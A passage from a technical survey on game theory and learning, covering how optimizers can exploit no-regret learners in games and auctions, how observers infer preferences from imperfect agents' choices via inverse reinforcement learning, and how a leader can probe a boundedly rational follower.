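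The learner's choice depends only on the differences between the columns' totals, so the three-column game can be drawn in two dimensions. The first coordinate is Left's lead over Right and the second is Mid's lead over Right, both divided by T. Playing Top moves the state from the origin to (0.05, −0.5), and playing Bottom then moves it to (−0.45, 0). The learner plays Left until the first coordinate falls to zero, then plays Right for the remaining 45% of the game. The state reaches the border of the region where the learner plays Mid just as the game ends. If the optimizer misjudged the length of the game and kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid and the optimizer would lose 2 per round.

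Two neighbouring stretches in the same region can be merged by averaging their mixes, which leaves the payoff unchanged, so the optimizer only has to change its mix at borders between regions. A path twice as long earns twice as much, so the optimizer can repeat a loop, or a path that ends in the same direction from the origin as it began but further out, with each repetition larger than the last. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan is always either a path of at most N stretches from the origin or a repeated path of at most N stretches.

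They also prove that the best value in this control problem is, to within any small margin, the most that a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner. They leave open how to find that value, even by a slow method.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

The idea of luring a learner and then charging it comes from Braverman and colleagues' work on auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it is randomly 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer knows its value in each round and runs a separate learning algorithm for each of the three values. A seller that posts the best fixed price earns an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

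Suppose instead that the buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price it learns only afterwards. The seller charges 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the last 600. A buyer with value 1 never loses by bidding. A mean-based buyer with value 1/2 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, so it keeps bidding to the end. With value 1/4, its accumulated gain runs out after round 800, and it stops bidding. The seller therefore sells at price 1 in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds, for a total revenue of 400.

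The seller can get arbitrarily close to 600, the entire value of the items to the buyer, by offering more bids to choose from and timing the free and expensive periods separately for each bid. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller needn't know how much the buyer is willing to pay. The result also holds if one of three buyers, each with a fixed value and learning on its own, turns up at random each round.

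This auction only works if the buyer considers bidding more than the item is worth to it. A sensible buyer can rule that out from the start in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, where overbidding never helps. Even if the buyer never overbids, the seller can earn more than the fixed price would bring. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400 and costs 1/4. A buyer with value 1 keeps bidding 1/2 after round 400 because the lower bid's total payoff doesn't catch up until the last round. The seller earns 350. Braverman and colleagues show that the best auction of this type charges winners their bids and lowers the minimum bid over time. Depending on the distribution of values, its revenue can be any number of times higher than the revenue from the best fixed price, or any number of times lower than the full value of the items.

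Braverman and colleagues point out that continuing to pay 1 for an item worth 1/2 is less foolish than it seems, because the buyer can't easily tell whether the high prices will last. They give the buyer a better algorithm, which also avoids regret for not having acted as though its value were lower. A buyer with value 1/2 would then notice that it would have kept a surplus by bidding as it does with value 1/4 and stopping after round 800. Against this algorithm, no selling strategy beats the best fixed price by more than a vanishing amount per round.

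### Protection and its price

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that a learner needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. From any sequence of payoffs on which an algorithm has swap regret R, they construct a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds. The constructed game may be unusual, with 2^N actions for the optimizer when the learner has N. So an algorithm with high swap regret could still be safe in the games it plays, such as any game where it has two actions.

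The protection slows learning, at least in the guarantees. Standard algorithms keep ordinary regret within a constant multiple of √(T log N), while the construction Mansour and colleagues cite for swap regret gives √(TN log N). With 100 actions, the bound is ten times higher. A learner that isn't facing a strategic opponent may reasonably prefer a standard algorithm.

In Bayesian games, the learner has private information, such as a buyer's value, and needs a different kind of protection. Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value, or "type", isn't enough, and Mansour and colleagues give a game in which the optimizer beats such a learner by a fixed amount per round. The earlier proof sorted rounds by the learner's action, but in a Bayesian game the learner in effect chooses an action for every type each round. Sorting by one type's action lumps together rounds in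 which the other types' actions differed, so the optimizer's average mix of actions may differ from one type to another, which no public commitment could achieve.

Mansour and colleagues therefore measure the learner's regret over whole plans. A learner's random play can usually be broken down into plans in several ways, and their measure, "polytope swap regret", uses the breakdown that gives the least regret. If the learner keeps this regret low, the optimizer can get no more than the Stackelberg value of the Bayesian game. They conjecture that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for this cap, but prove necessity only for a weaker measure. Their algorithm must track every plan, and three actions with ten types already make 59,049 plans.

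Some learners also have a limited budget, as an advertiser might. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents an algorithm for such learners that never overspends and needs no prior knowledge of the game. The algorithm limits the optimizer's total payoff to a budgeted version of the Stackelberg benchmark, plus an error that grows with the square root of T.

### Two learners at once

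With more than one learner, the optimizer can get less than its Stackelberg value, the minimum it can guarantee against a single learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners, who each get 1 if they play Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action, so its payoff depends entirely on what the learners do. It gets 1 from Bottom and Right and 0 from Top and Left. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers. But two no-regret learners that start with Top and Left have no reason to move, so the optimizer gets 0.

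This example isn't very damaging, since it depends on an optimistic definition of the Stackelberg value. D'Andrea's other example uses the pessimistic definition, in which the learners settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. Here the optimizer gets 0 whenever the learners coordinate, 1 from (Top, Right), and −1 from (Bottom, Left). Every equilibrium gives it 0, but it averages −1/3 if the learners cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right), and (Bottom, Left), as they can. Each learner then coordinates in two rounds out of three, at least as often as if it had played either action throughout.

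The learners' moves become correlated because both respond to the same history, and they never settle on an equilibrium in which each randomizes independently. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out that this correlation can arise even if their algorithms share no source of randomness. D'Andrea repairs the guarantee by assuming the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which no learner would gain by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. The optimizer can secure nearly its payoff in that worst equilibrium if the learners have no regret about such replacements. In the cycling example, the repaired value is exactly −1/3.

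### How hard is the best plan to compute?

The optimizer can use linear programming, a standard method, to quickly find the best commitment, which secures its Stackelberg value. Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner can be much harder. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first proof of this hardness, for a learner that always plays the action with the highest total, a rule known as fictitious play. It showed that a fast method for finding nearly optimal plans could also detect whether a network contains a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. That problem is NP-hard, so it has no fast solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the proof relies on a difference of a single point in the optimizer's payoff over the whole game, and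 fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a plan against multiplicative weights that comes within cT points of the best one, for some constant c > 0. The shortfall now grows with the length of the game. Their proof uses the travelling salesman problem with all distances equal to 1 or 2, which is hard to approximate within a factor of about 535/534. The theorem therefore does not rule out fast methods that get most of the available payoff.

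The optimizer in these results had to choose a definite action in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, find that the problem is still hard when the optimizer can randomize, for every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough. They encode the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked. The optimizer "activates" a point by making one of the learner's actions attractive, then "harvests" it for reward. Other learner actions serve as alarms that cut the reward if the optimizer activates two linked points.

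These results limit only real optimizers, which have limited computation, and the hard games are specially built. Assos and colleagues list fast solutions for auctions, contracts, persuasion, games with two actions per player, and learners with very little memory. A real optimizer may also not know which algorithm the learner uses. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's algorithm. If the learner turns out to have no swap regret, the Stackelberg strategy is the optimizer's best choice.

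In zero-sum games, good plans are easy to find, though there is less to gain. Suppose the optimizer plays matching pennies against multiplicative weights and alternates between heads and tails. After a round of heads, the learner becomes slightly more likely to play tails, because tails would have won. The optimizer then plays tails and wins tanh(η) on average, after which the learner's totals for heads and tails are equal again. If η is 0.01, the optimizer earns about 50 points over 10,000 rounds.

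The optimizer can also profit while the learner is discovering which of its actions are bad. In a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, Assos and colleagues show that a constant strategy is optimal and earns at most log(m)/η above the value of the game if the learner has m actions. If one of three actions is bad and the other two are equally good against the optimizer's strategy, the optimizer earns about log(3/2)/η extra in a long game, or 41 points when η is 0.01. This amount doesn't depend on how bad the action is, because the learner abandons a worse action sooner. A smaller η reduces the gains from alternation but makes the learner slower to abandon its bad actions.

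*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes the learner's regret as a limit on all such gains. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that reach this limit to within a constant factor, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis get gains of the same order without randomizing. However, the limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the possible gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. A gain of 50 points over 10,000 rounds is only 0.005 per round.

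### People playing against algorithms

The optimizer in these models knows the learner's payoffs and plans without effort. Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) tested whether ordinary people can also exploit learning algorithms in *Rage against the machines*. In a large internet experiment, participants played against computers that followed one of five rules: best response, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They weren't told which. Many tried to influence the algorithm for later benefit, which the researchers call "strategic teaching". Every algorithm except imitation could be exploited.

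The working-paper version by Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2005) describes the setting as a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. To see how teaching can work there, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If both firms best-respond to each other, each produces 4 and earns 16. If a person instead keeps producing 6, a best-responding algorithm will cut its output to 3. The person then earns 18 and the algorithm 9.

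An imitator that copies whichever firm earned more in the last round is much harder to teach. When the person produces 6 and the imitator 4, the price is 2, so the person earns 12 and the imitator 8. The imitator then raises its output to 6, the price drops to 0, and neither earns anything. As long as the price is positive, the firm that produces more earns more, so the imitator never learns to let the other firm produce more. Like the automaton that always goes straight in Chicken, it does well because its opponent can't teach it to yield.

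The experiment put people in the optimizer's position, so it can't show how easily an optimizer could steer a person. Some evidence on people as learners comes from Bing's advertising auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and co-authors which found that most bidders behaved consistently with no-regret learning. The researchers didn't observe what a click was worth to each bidder, and counted a bidder as consistent if its bids would be free of regret for some value per click. This test is fairly lenient, and many no-regret algorithms that would pass it aren't mean-based, so the result doesn't establish that a seller could lure these bidders into overpaying.

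## What do an imperfect agent's choices reveal about its preferences and its errors?

Like the researchers who studied Bing's bidders, an optimizer that can only watch a limited agent has to work from a record of choices. It tries to infer the agent's reward function, the numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that makes none, but only if the observer already knows something about how the mistakes arise.

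### What mistakes reveal

Suppose the agent follows the Boltzmann response, choosing each action a with probability p(a) proportional to exp(β·R(a)), where R(a) is the action's reward. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels everything they have in common, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log[p(a)/p(b)].

Someone who orders tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% orders tea 2.7 times as often as coffee. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so tea is worth about 1/β more to them than coffee. If β is 7.6, the figure from one pair of experiments with people, the difference is about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

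A perfectly rational agent with the same tastes would order tea every time, whether tea was slightly better or far better. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) point out that changing the values of the available actions without changing their order leaves the best action the same. An observer of perfect choices can therefore learn at most which actions are best in each situation. A random agent reveals even less, since it orders tea half the time whatever it prefers.

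Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that the difference between what an observer can learn from an irrational agent and from a rational one can be as large as possible. In their example, one action has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward that is a positive whole number. A perfectly rational agent always takes the second action, so the observer learns nothing about the size of the reward. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes that action 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Each reward leads to a different frequency, so an observer that knew the frequency exactly would know the reward.

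A real observer has to estimate the frequency from a limited record. To tell a payment of 9 from a payment of 10, it would have to distinguish one mistake in about 8,000 choices from one in about 22,000. For a fixed difference in reward and a known β, the estimate is most precise when the agent takes the better action about 92% of the time. A more accurate agent makes too few mistakes for the observer to estimate their frequency well, and a noisier agent's choices depend too little on the rewards. At the ideal noise level, 100 choices are typically enough to estimate the difference to within about 15%.

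The observer can recover only the differences between rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choices. To recover the size of those differences, it also has to know β, because the choices depend only on the product β × R. An observer that assumed β was 2 when it was really 1 would halve every difference but still rank the actions correctly. A varying β is a bigger problem, because the observer could mistake a change in β for a change in preference. Someone who orders tea 73% of the time at breakfast and 88% of the time at dinner may prefer it twice as strongly in the evening, or may just pay more attention then.

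A perfectly rational agent reveals how strong its preferences are when it has to choose under uncertainty. Consider a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. At exactly 20%, she is indifferent between a one-in-five risk of leaving a sick patient untreated and a four-in-five risk of treating a healthy one, so she must think a missed disease is four times as bad as a needless treatment. If every test gave a clear answer, she would treat the sick, send the healthy home and reveal nothing about this trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that such trade-offs are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. An observer can still identify them when the decision-maker isn't optimal.

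### Recovering a follower's payoffs

A leader in a Stackelberg game can use the Boltzmann inversion to learn what the follower wants. Wu and colleagues assume that the follower gives a Boltzmann response, that the leader knows β, and that the leader can choose which commitments to try. The leader has m actions and the follower has n. Only differences between the follower's payoffs affect its choices, so the leader needs to learn n − 1 differences for each of its own actions. If the leader could see the exact probabilities of the follower's responses, each commitment would give it n − 1 equations. It could then recover all the differences from m suitably varied commitments, however many actions the follower had.

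In the two-by-two commitment game, a follower with β = 2 answers Up with Left and Down with Right, each 88% of the time. Inverting these frequencies correctly gives a payoff difference of 1 in each row, and the leader can work out that the follower is indifferent at an even mix of Up and Down.

More realistically, the leader sees a single action each round. Wu and colleagues show that it then needs a number of rounds proportional to

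m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

to recover the follower's payoffs with an average error of ε/β, apart from the constants that can't affect the follower's choices. Here δ is the chance of failure and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any of its actions in reply to the leader's commitments. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. An action that the follower plays once in a thousand rounds is expensive to learn about, because ρ is then 0.001, whereas for typical Boltzmann followers it is around 1/n.

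Known methods for learning from perfectly rational followers can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game. This is because an action may be the follower's best response to only a narrow range of commitments, and the leader may have to try a great many commitments before it sees that action. A Boltzmann follower plays every action some of the time. In the earlier game, where one action is always worth 0.9 to the follower and the other is worth 1, a follower with β = 7.6 makes mistakes often enough for the leader to work out that the worse action is only 0.1 worse.

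The advantage doesn't hold in every game. In the two-by-two game, a dozen probes of a perfectly rational follower locate its switching point to within about 0.0005, whereas a thousand rounds of Up and a thousand of Down against the follower with β = 2 would typically locate it only to within 0.02. The probes don't show how much the follower cares, but a leader facing a perfectly rational follower doesn't need to know that.

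A leader can also use what it learns from a noisy follower against a perfectly rational one with the same payoffs. Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with accurate enough estimates can find a nearly optimal commitment, as long as each of the follower's actions is the best response, by a clear margin, to some commitment. They tested their method only on computer-generated games, because real data on how people respond in security games are confidential. With β between 0.5 and 16, the estimation errors shrank steadily with more rounds. Some followers were so rational that they nearly always gave the same response, so the researchers had the leader mix other actions into its commitment until the responses varied. This helped, but the results still worsened as β rose further.

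### Watching an agent that is still learning

The inversion treats the agent's habits as fixed, but a limited agent may still be learning what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer that sees such a learner's actions but not the rewards it receives. In each round, the observer estimates the reward function from the actions so far.

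An observer of a no-regret learner can find a nearly best action by always guessing that the learner's most recent action is the best. Each guess is as good as the action it copies, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the learner's regret, and their average loss goes to zero.

The learner's other preferences can stay hidden. Suppose a learner with three actions plays the first in every round. It has no regret if the first action is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, or if all three are worth 1/3. The first action's advantage over the others is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the learner plays identically in both. Any estimate of that advantage will therefore be off by at least 1/2 in one of the cases, however long the observer watches.

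A learner that plays one action forever avoids regret only if its first choice happened to be the best one. An algorithm that sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, and that avoids regret whatever those rewards are, has to try the other actions too. An observer that knew the algorithm could learn about the learner's preferences from how quickly it abandons the worse actions. For example, if the learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size η of 0.01, and one of two actions pays 1 more than the other in every round, the learner will be choosing the better action 73% of the time after 100 rounds. With an advantage of only 0.5, reaching 73% takes 200 rounds. The impossibility result therefore applies to an observer that knows only that the learner has no regret.

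Abdel Sadek and colleagues get better results when the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on its own reward estimates and those estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and applies the inversion to these frequencies. Early choices distort the frequencies, but less and less as the rounds accumulate. Suppose a learner with β = 1 values two actions equally for 100 rounds, then learns that one is worth 1 more than the other. The observer's estimate of the difference will be about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000.

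In general, if the learner's errors add up to at most a constant multiple of √T over T rounds, the observer's errors add up to slightly more, on the order of √(T log T), so the observer's average error also goes to zero. The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weak if the learner rarely takes one of them. A similar result holds when the learner moves between situations, if the observer counts the choices in each situation separately.

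Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how closely the observer can match the choice probabilities that this learner converges to. They conjecture that the total error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, can be kept to the order of β√(NT) for N actions in a single situation, with a similar bound for several situations. If they are right, the observer can also guarantee that it finds a nearly best action. Their proven result partly provides this guarantee, since an action chosen using estimates that are off by at most e falls short of the best by at most 2e. But unlike the conjectured bounds, that result weakens when the learner rarely takes some action.

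### Preferences and errors can trade places

All these methods assume that the agent tends to choose what it prefers, but its choices alone don't show this. Someone who orders tea 73% of the time might have a β of 1 and value tea 1 unit more than coffee. They might instead have a β of −1, meaning they tend to choose what they like less, and value tea 1 unit less than coffee. The product β × R is the same, so the person would behave the same way in both cases.

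Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is completely general. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and that contains all of the agent's errors. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation and looks for a pair that produces this behaviour. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. Three of the pairs are especially simple:

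| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and produces the agent's behaviour anyway | 0 for everything |

A smoker who keeps failing to quit could want every cigarette, as the rational account holds, or hate every one and always do what they hate, as the anti-rational account holds. More data can't tell the two accounts apart, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. An observer that acts on the agent's behalf could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever the observer does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible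 under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Such a program needs only a short addition to produce the agent's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs in the table can be built from the behaviour with only a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum. Preferring simplicity also doesn't separate the true pair from its mirror image, in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner reverses every reward, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs. These results hold in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

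Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a reasonable account of a person, one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is more complex than the pairs in the table. They argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors, so the account would have to include somebody's verdict on each. The claim is plausible, but the main objection doesn't depend on it, because an observer guided by simplicity would have no reason to prefer the reasonable account even if it were as simple as the others.

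The objection matters much less to an optimizer that only wants to exploit the other party. Every pair predicts the same behaviour, so a seller who knows what a buyer will do at each price can set the most profitable price without knowing whether the buyer enjoys the purchases. But an optimizer that wants to help has to know which choices are mistakes.

### Assumptions that can separate them

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can't learn these assumptions from observation, but quite modest ones may be enough. For example, assuming that β is positive rules out the possibility that the tea drinker likes tea least.

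An observer might also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She could want Bob's money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. She could also want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that he will. An observer who could read her reasoning as a computer program would see whether she stays in when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or when it is below. But the observer would still need to know which part of the program represents that estimate, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

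*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the analyst choose how much to assume about an agent. The analyst fixes some of the parameters that describe the agent, such as its goals, and infers the rest from its behaviour, such as how biased its beliefs are or how flexibly it decides. For example, an analyst could compare how cautious two doctors are by assuming that they want the same thing for their patients. If the doctors want different things, the analyst would mistake a difference in values for a difference in judgement.

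Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, false beliefs and biases together. Their agents make Boltzmann choices and may discount future rewards hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. An agent that discounts this way can prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop from a distance and still want the doughnut more when standing outside the shop. If it doesn't foresee this change, it takes the short route past the doughnut shop and gives in, but if it does, it may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

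The program starts with a range of possible agents and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In one test, an agent headed for the café by the short route but ended up with a doughnut. The program found two good explanations. Either the agent's choices were very noisy, or the agent preferred the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In the second case, the agent couldn't have preferred the café by much, or it would have resisted. In another test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

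A probability of 0.59 isn't much better than a coin toss, and a false belief could also explain the agent's choice. An agent that takes the long route might be avoiding doughnuts, or it might be heading for a noodle shop that it doesn't know is closed. Evans and colleagues also showed some of these routes to human volunteers, who had already seen the agent choose the café on earlier trips. The volunteers rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the short route and avoiding it as the most plausible explanation of the long one. The program's inferences are therefore much like people's, but people's judgements rest on normative assumptions too, so the agreement doesn't prove that either is right about what someone really wants.

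Nobody can directly observe people's true preferences, so Chan and colleagues used simulated agents whose reward functions they knew. They started from the standard formula for planning ahead and changed one part at a time. The resulting agents included ones that were noisy, short-sighted, too optimistic, or too confident that they could control chance events. In small random environments, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting at which an observer with a correct model of the bias could infer the rewards better than from a perfectly rational agent.

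A simulated driver shows how a bias can help an observer learn an agent's preferences. The driver wants to move into the next lane, and the observer tries to infer which of four levels describes how much it cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars at every level, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if it cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if it cares a lot. On average, watching this driver gives the observer about one of the two bits needed to tell the four levels apart. Biased drivers aren't always more informative, but here planning less far ahead makes the driver's choice depend on its preferences.

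### When the observer assumes the wrong errors

The observer benefits from an agent's bias only if it knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted agent went for a small nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one farther away, and the observer concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger. The observer often did considerably better when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, and even when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results all come from simulated agents with one bias each, while a person may have many at once.

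Skalse and Abate have studied mathematically how wrong an assumption about an agent can be before it leads to bad inferences. An assumption is robust to an error if an observer that makes this error still recovers nearly the right reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of perfect rationality isn't robust to any error, while the Boltzmann assumption is robust to many. For example, overestimating β only shrinks the inferred rewards. But none of the standard assumptions is robust to a mistake about how the agent discounts the future or how its environment works.

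A wrong discount rate can reverse the observer's predictions. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a coffee now and a cake ten steps later, and values each reward 10% less for every step of delay. The cake must then be worth about 2.9 coffees to the agent. An observer that assumes a discount of 1% per step will conclude that it is worth only 1.1 coffees. The observer will therefore predict that the agent prefers two coffees right away to a cake right away, when the agent actually prefers the cake.

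Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in inferred rewards by whether two reward functions rank the agent's possible ways of behaving in the same order. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing the preferences. They conclude that a very slight mistake about how the agent chooses can make these errors very large.

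The Boltzmann inversion is sensitive to small changes in behaviour. An agent that takes the worse of two actions once in 1,000 choices reveals a difference of 6.9/β. If it presses the wrong button by accident in another 1% of choices, it takes the worse action 1.1% of the time, and the inferred difference falls to 4.5/β, so the observer would underestimate the agent's preference by a third.

Even a correct model of the agent's errors may not be enough for the optimizer to use the inferred rewards in a new environment. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Boltzmann choices leave little ambiguity about the reward function if the observer uses that function in the environment where it watched the agent. In a new environment, reward functions that were equivalent in the old one can imply different actions.

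An observer can lower its risk of drawing wrong conclusions by assuming less about the agent. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues include a method for agents known only to choose an option within a margin δ of the best. If such an agent orders tea, the observer concludes only that coffee isn't better by more than δ. The observer doesn't need a theory of why the agent makes mistakes, but it still has to assume that the agent is trying to get what it wants, and it can't learn about preferences smaller than δ from a single choice.

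## How should the rational agent probe the other, and can it be misled?

A passive observer can learn only from the choices the limited agent happens to face, but an optimizer that takes part in the game can set up choices that test what it doesn't yet know. The most informative move is rarely the most profitable one, so probing usually means giving up some payoff. Probing can also mislead the optimizer, since an agent that expects the optimizer to use its answers may have a reason to give false ones.

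### The price of a question

In the two-by-two commitment game, the follower wants to match Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader always gets 1 point, plus 1 if it plays Up and 2 if the follower plays Right. Suppose the leader knows that the follower switches from Right to Left when the probability of Up passes a threshold between 25% and 75%, and considers every threshold in that range equally likely. The leader can exploit this knowledge by committing to 25% forever, which earns 3.25 per round, or it can explore by trying 50% once. If the follower still plays Right, the leader gains 0.25 in that round and in every later one. If the follower plays Left, the leader earns only 1.5 in that round but learns that the threshold is in the lower half of the range.

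Each such probe halves the range, which halves the possible gain from the next probe, but a failed probe always loses the leader nearly 2 points. With N rounds left, testing the middle of a range of width w is worthwhile only if w is greater than about 4/N. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the leader should therefore probe seven times and then stay with the highest share of Up that it knows to be safe.

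When the leader has three actions, its possible mixes form a triangle, which the follower's best responses divide into regions with straight borders. Within a region the leader's payoff changes linearly, so the best commitment lies at a corner of some region, and the leader has to locate the borders to find it. Letchford and colleagues' method starts from two mixes that the follower answers differently and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it reaches a border. It then searches again near that point to find the border's direction.

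In larger games, this can take an enormous number of queries. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* that the method's worst case grows exponentially with both the leader's number of actions and the number of bits needed to write the payoffs. Peng and co-authors later removed the exponential dependence on bits. Their method still needs exponentially many queries when both players have many actions, and they proved that every method does. If either player has only a few actions, the number of queries stays manageable. For example, a region has at most 286 corners when the leader has three actions and the follower ten, but the bound rises to 184,756 when both have ten.

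Bacchiocchi and colleagues also found a flaw in Peng's method. A search that starts extremely close to a border may have to halve the segment many times before it can distinguish the two sides. With 20-bit payoffs, a single search could take on the order of a million queries. Their algorithm avoids this by starting only from mixes with a limited number of digits, but it then has to balance the number of queries against the chance that the search never finishes. As with the combination-lock automata, unlimited computing power doesn't shorten these searches.

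### Choosing the most informative move

A Boltzmann follower gives noisy replies, so the leader can't settle a question with one probe, but it can choose its moves to learn as much as possible from each reply. The standard measure of how much it can learn is Fisher information, which grows with how strongly the probabilities of the replies depend on the unknown quantity. After N replies, the typical error of a good estimate is about 1/√(N × Fisher information per reply).

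Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game knows everything about the follower except how much it prefers Left to Right when the leader plays Up. The true value is 1, and β is 2. If the leader commits to Up with probability p and the follower then plays Right with probability q, each reply carries information

β² p² q(1 − q).

The factor p² appears because the follower's taste when facing Up has little effect on its choice if Up is unlikely. The factor q(1 − q) is small when the follower nearly always gives the same reply. The product is highest at about 85% Up, where it equals 0.46. At the leader's most profitable commitment, 6% Up, it is only 0.0018, about 250 times smaller. After 100 rounds, committing to 85% Up would give a typical error of 0.15, while committing to 6% Up would give an error more than twice as large as the quantity being estimated. But the leader earns 2.25 per round at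 85% Up, compared with 2.77 at 6%.

The leader can't calculate exactly how informative an action will be, since that depends on the value it is trying to learn. The first algorithm in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* uses the latest estimate instead. In each round, the leader finds the payoffs that make all the replies so far most probable, then takes the action that would be most informative if those payoffs were right. With several unknowns, it can maximize the total information, shrink the joint range of uncertainty, or focus on the unknown it knows least about. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimates converge to the true values.

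A second algorithm takes the leader's own costs into account. It chooses the action that minimizes

expected cost − ρ × information,

where the weight ρ falls to zero over time. In the version the researchers simulated, ρ also drops almost to zero once new replies barely change the estimate.

The simulated follower had three unknown numbers in its cost function. In 50 runs of 20 rounds, the first algorithm's estimates varied less than those of a leader that chose its actions at random. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, the second algorithm got closer to the ideal action in the early rounds than a leader that minimized only its expected cost. Later the two did about equally well. The theory covers only the long run, and the leader has to know the follower's rationality parameter beforehand.

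The leader that never explored caught up because, by assumption, every action it could take distinguished between all the possible payoffs. This assumption fails in the two-by-two game. A leader that always plays Down learns nothing about how the follower answers Up, so it could keep playing Down forever because of a wrong first guess. It would lose only about 0.005 per round against a follower with β = 2, but 0.21 per round against one with β = 7.6.

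### Testing for a bias

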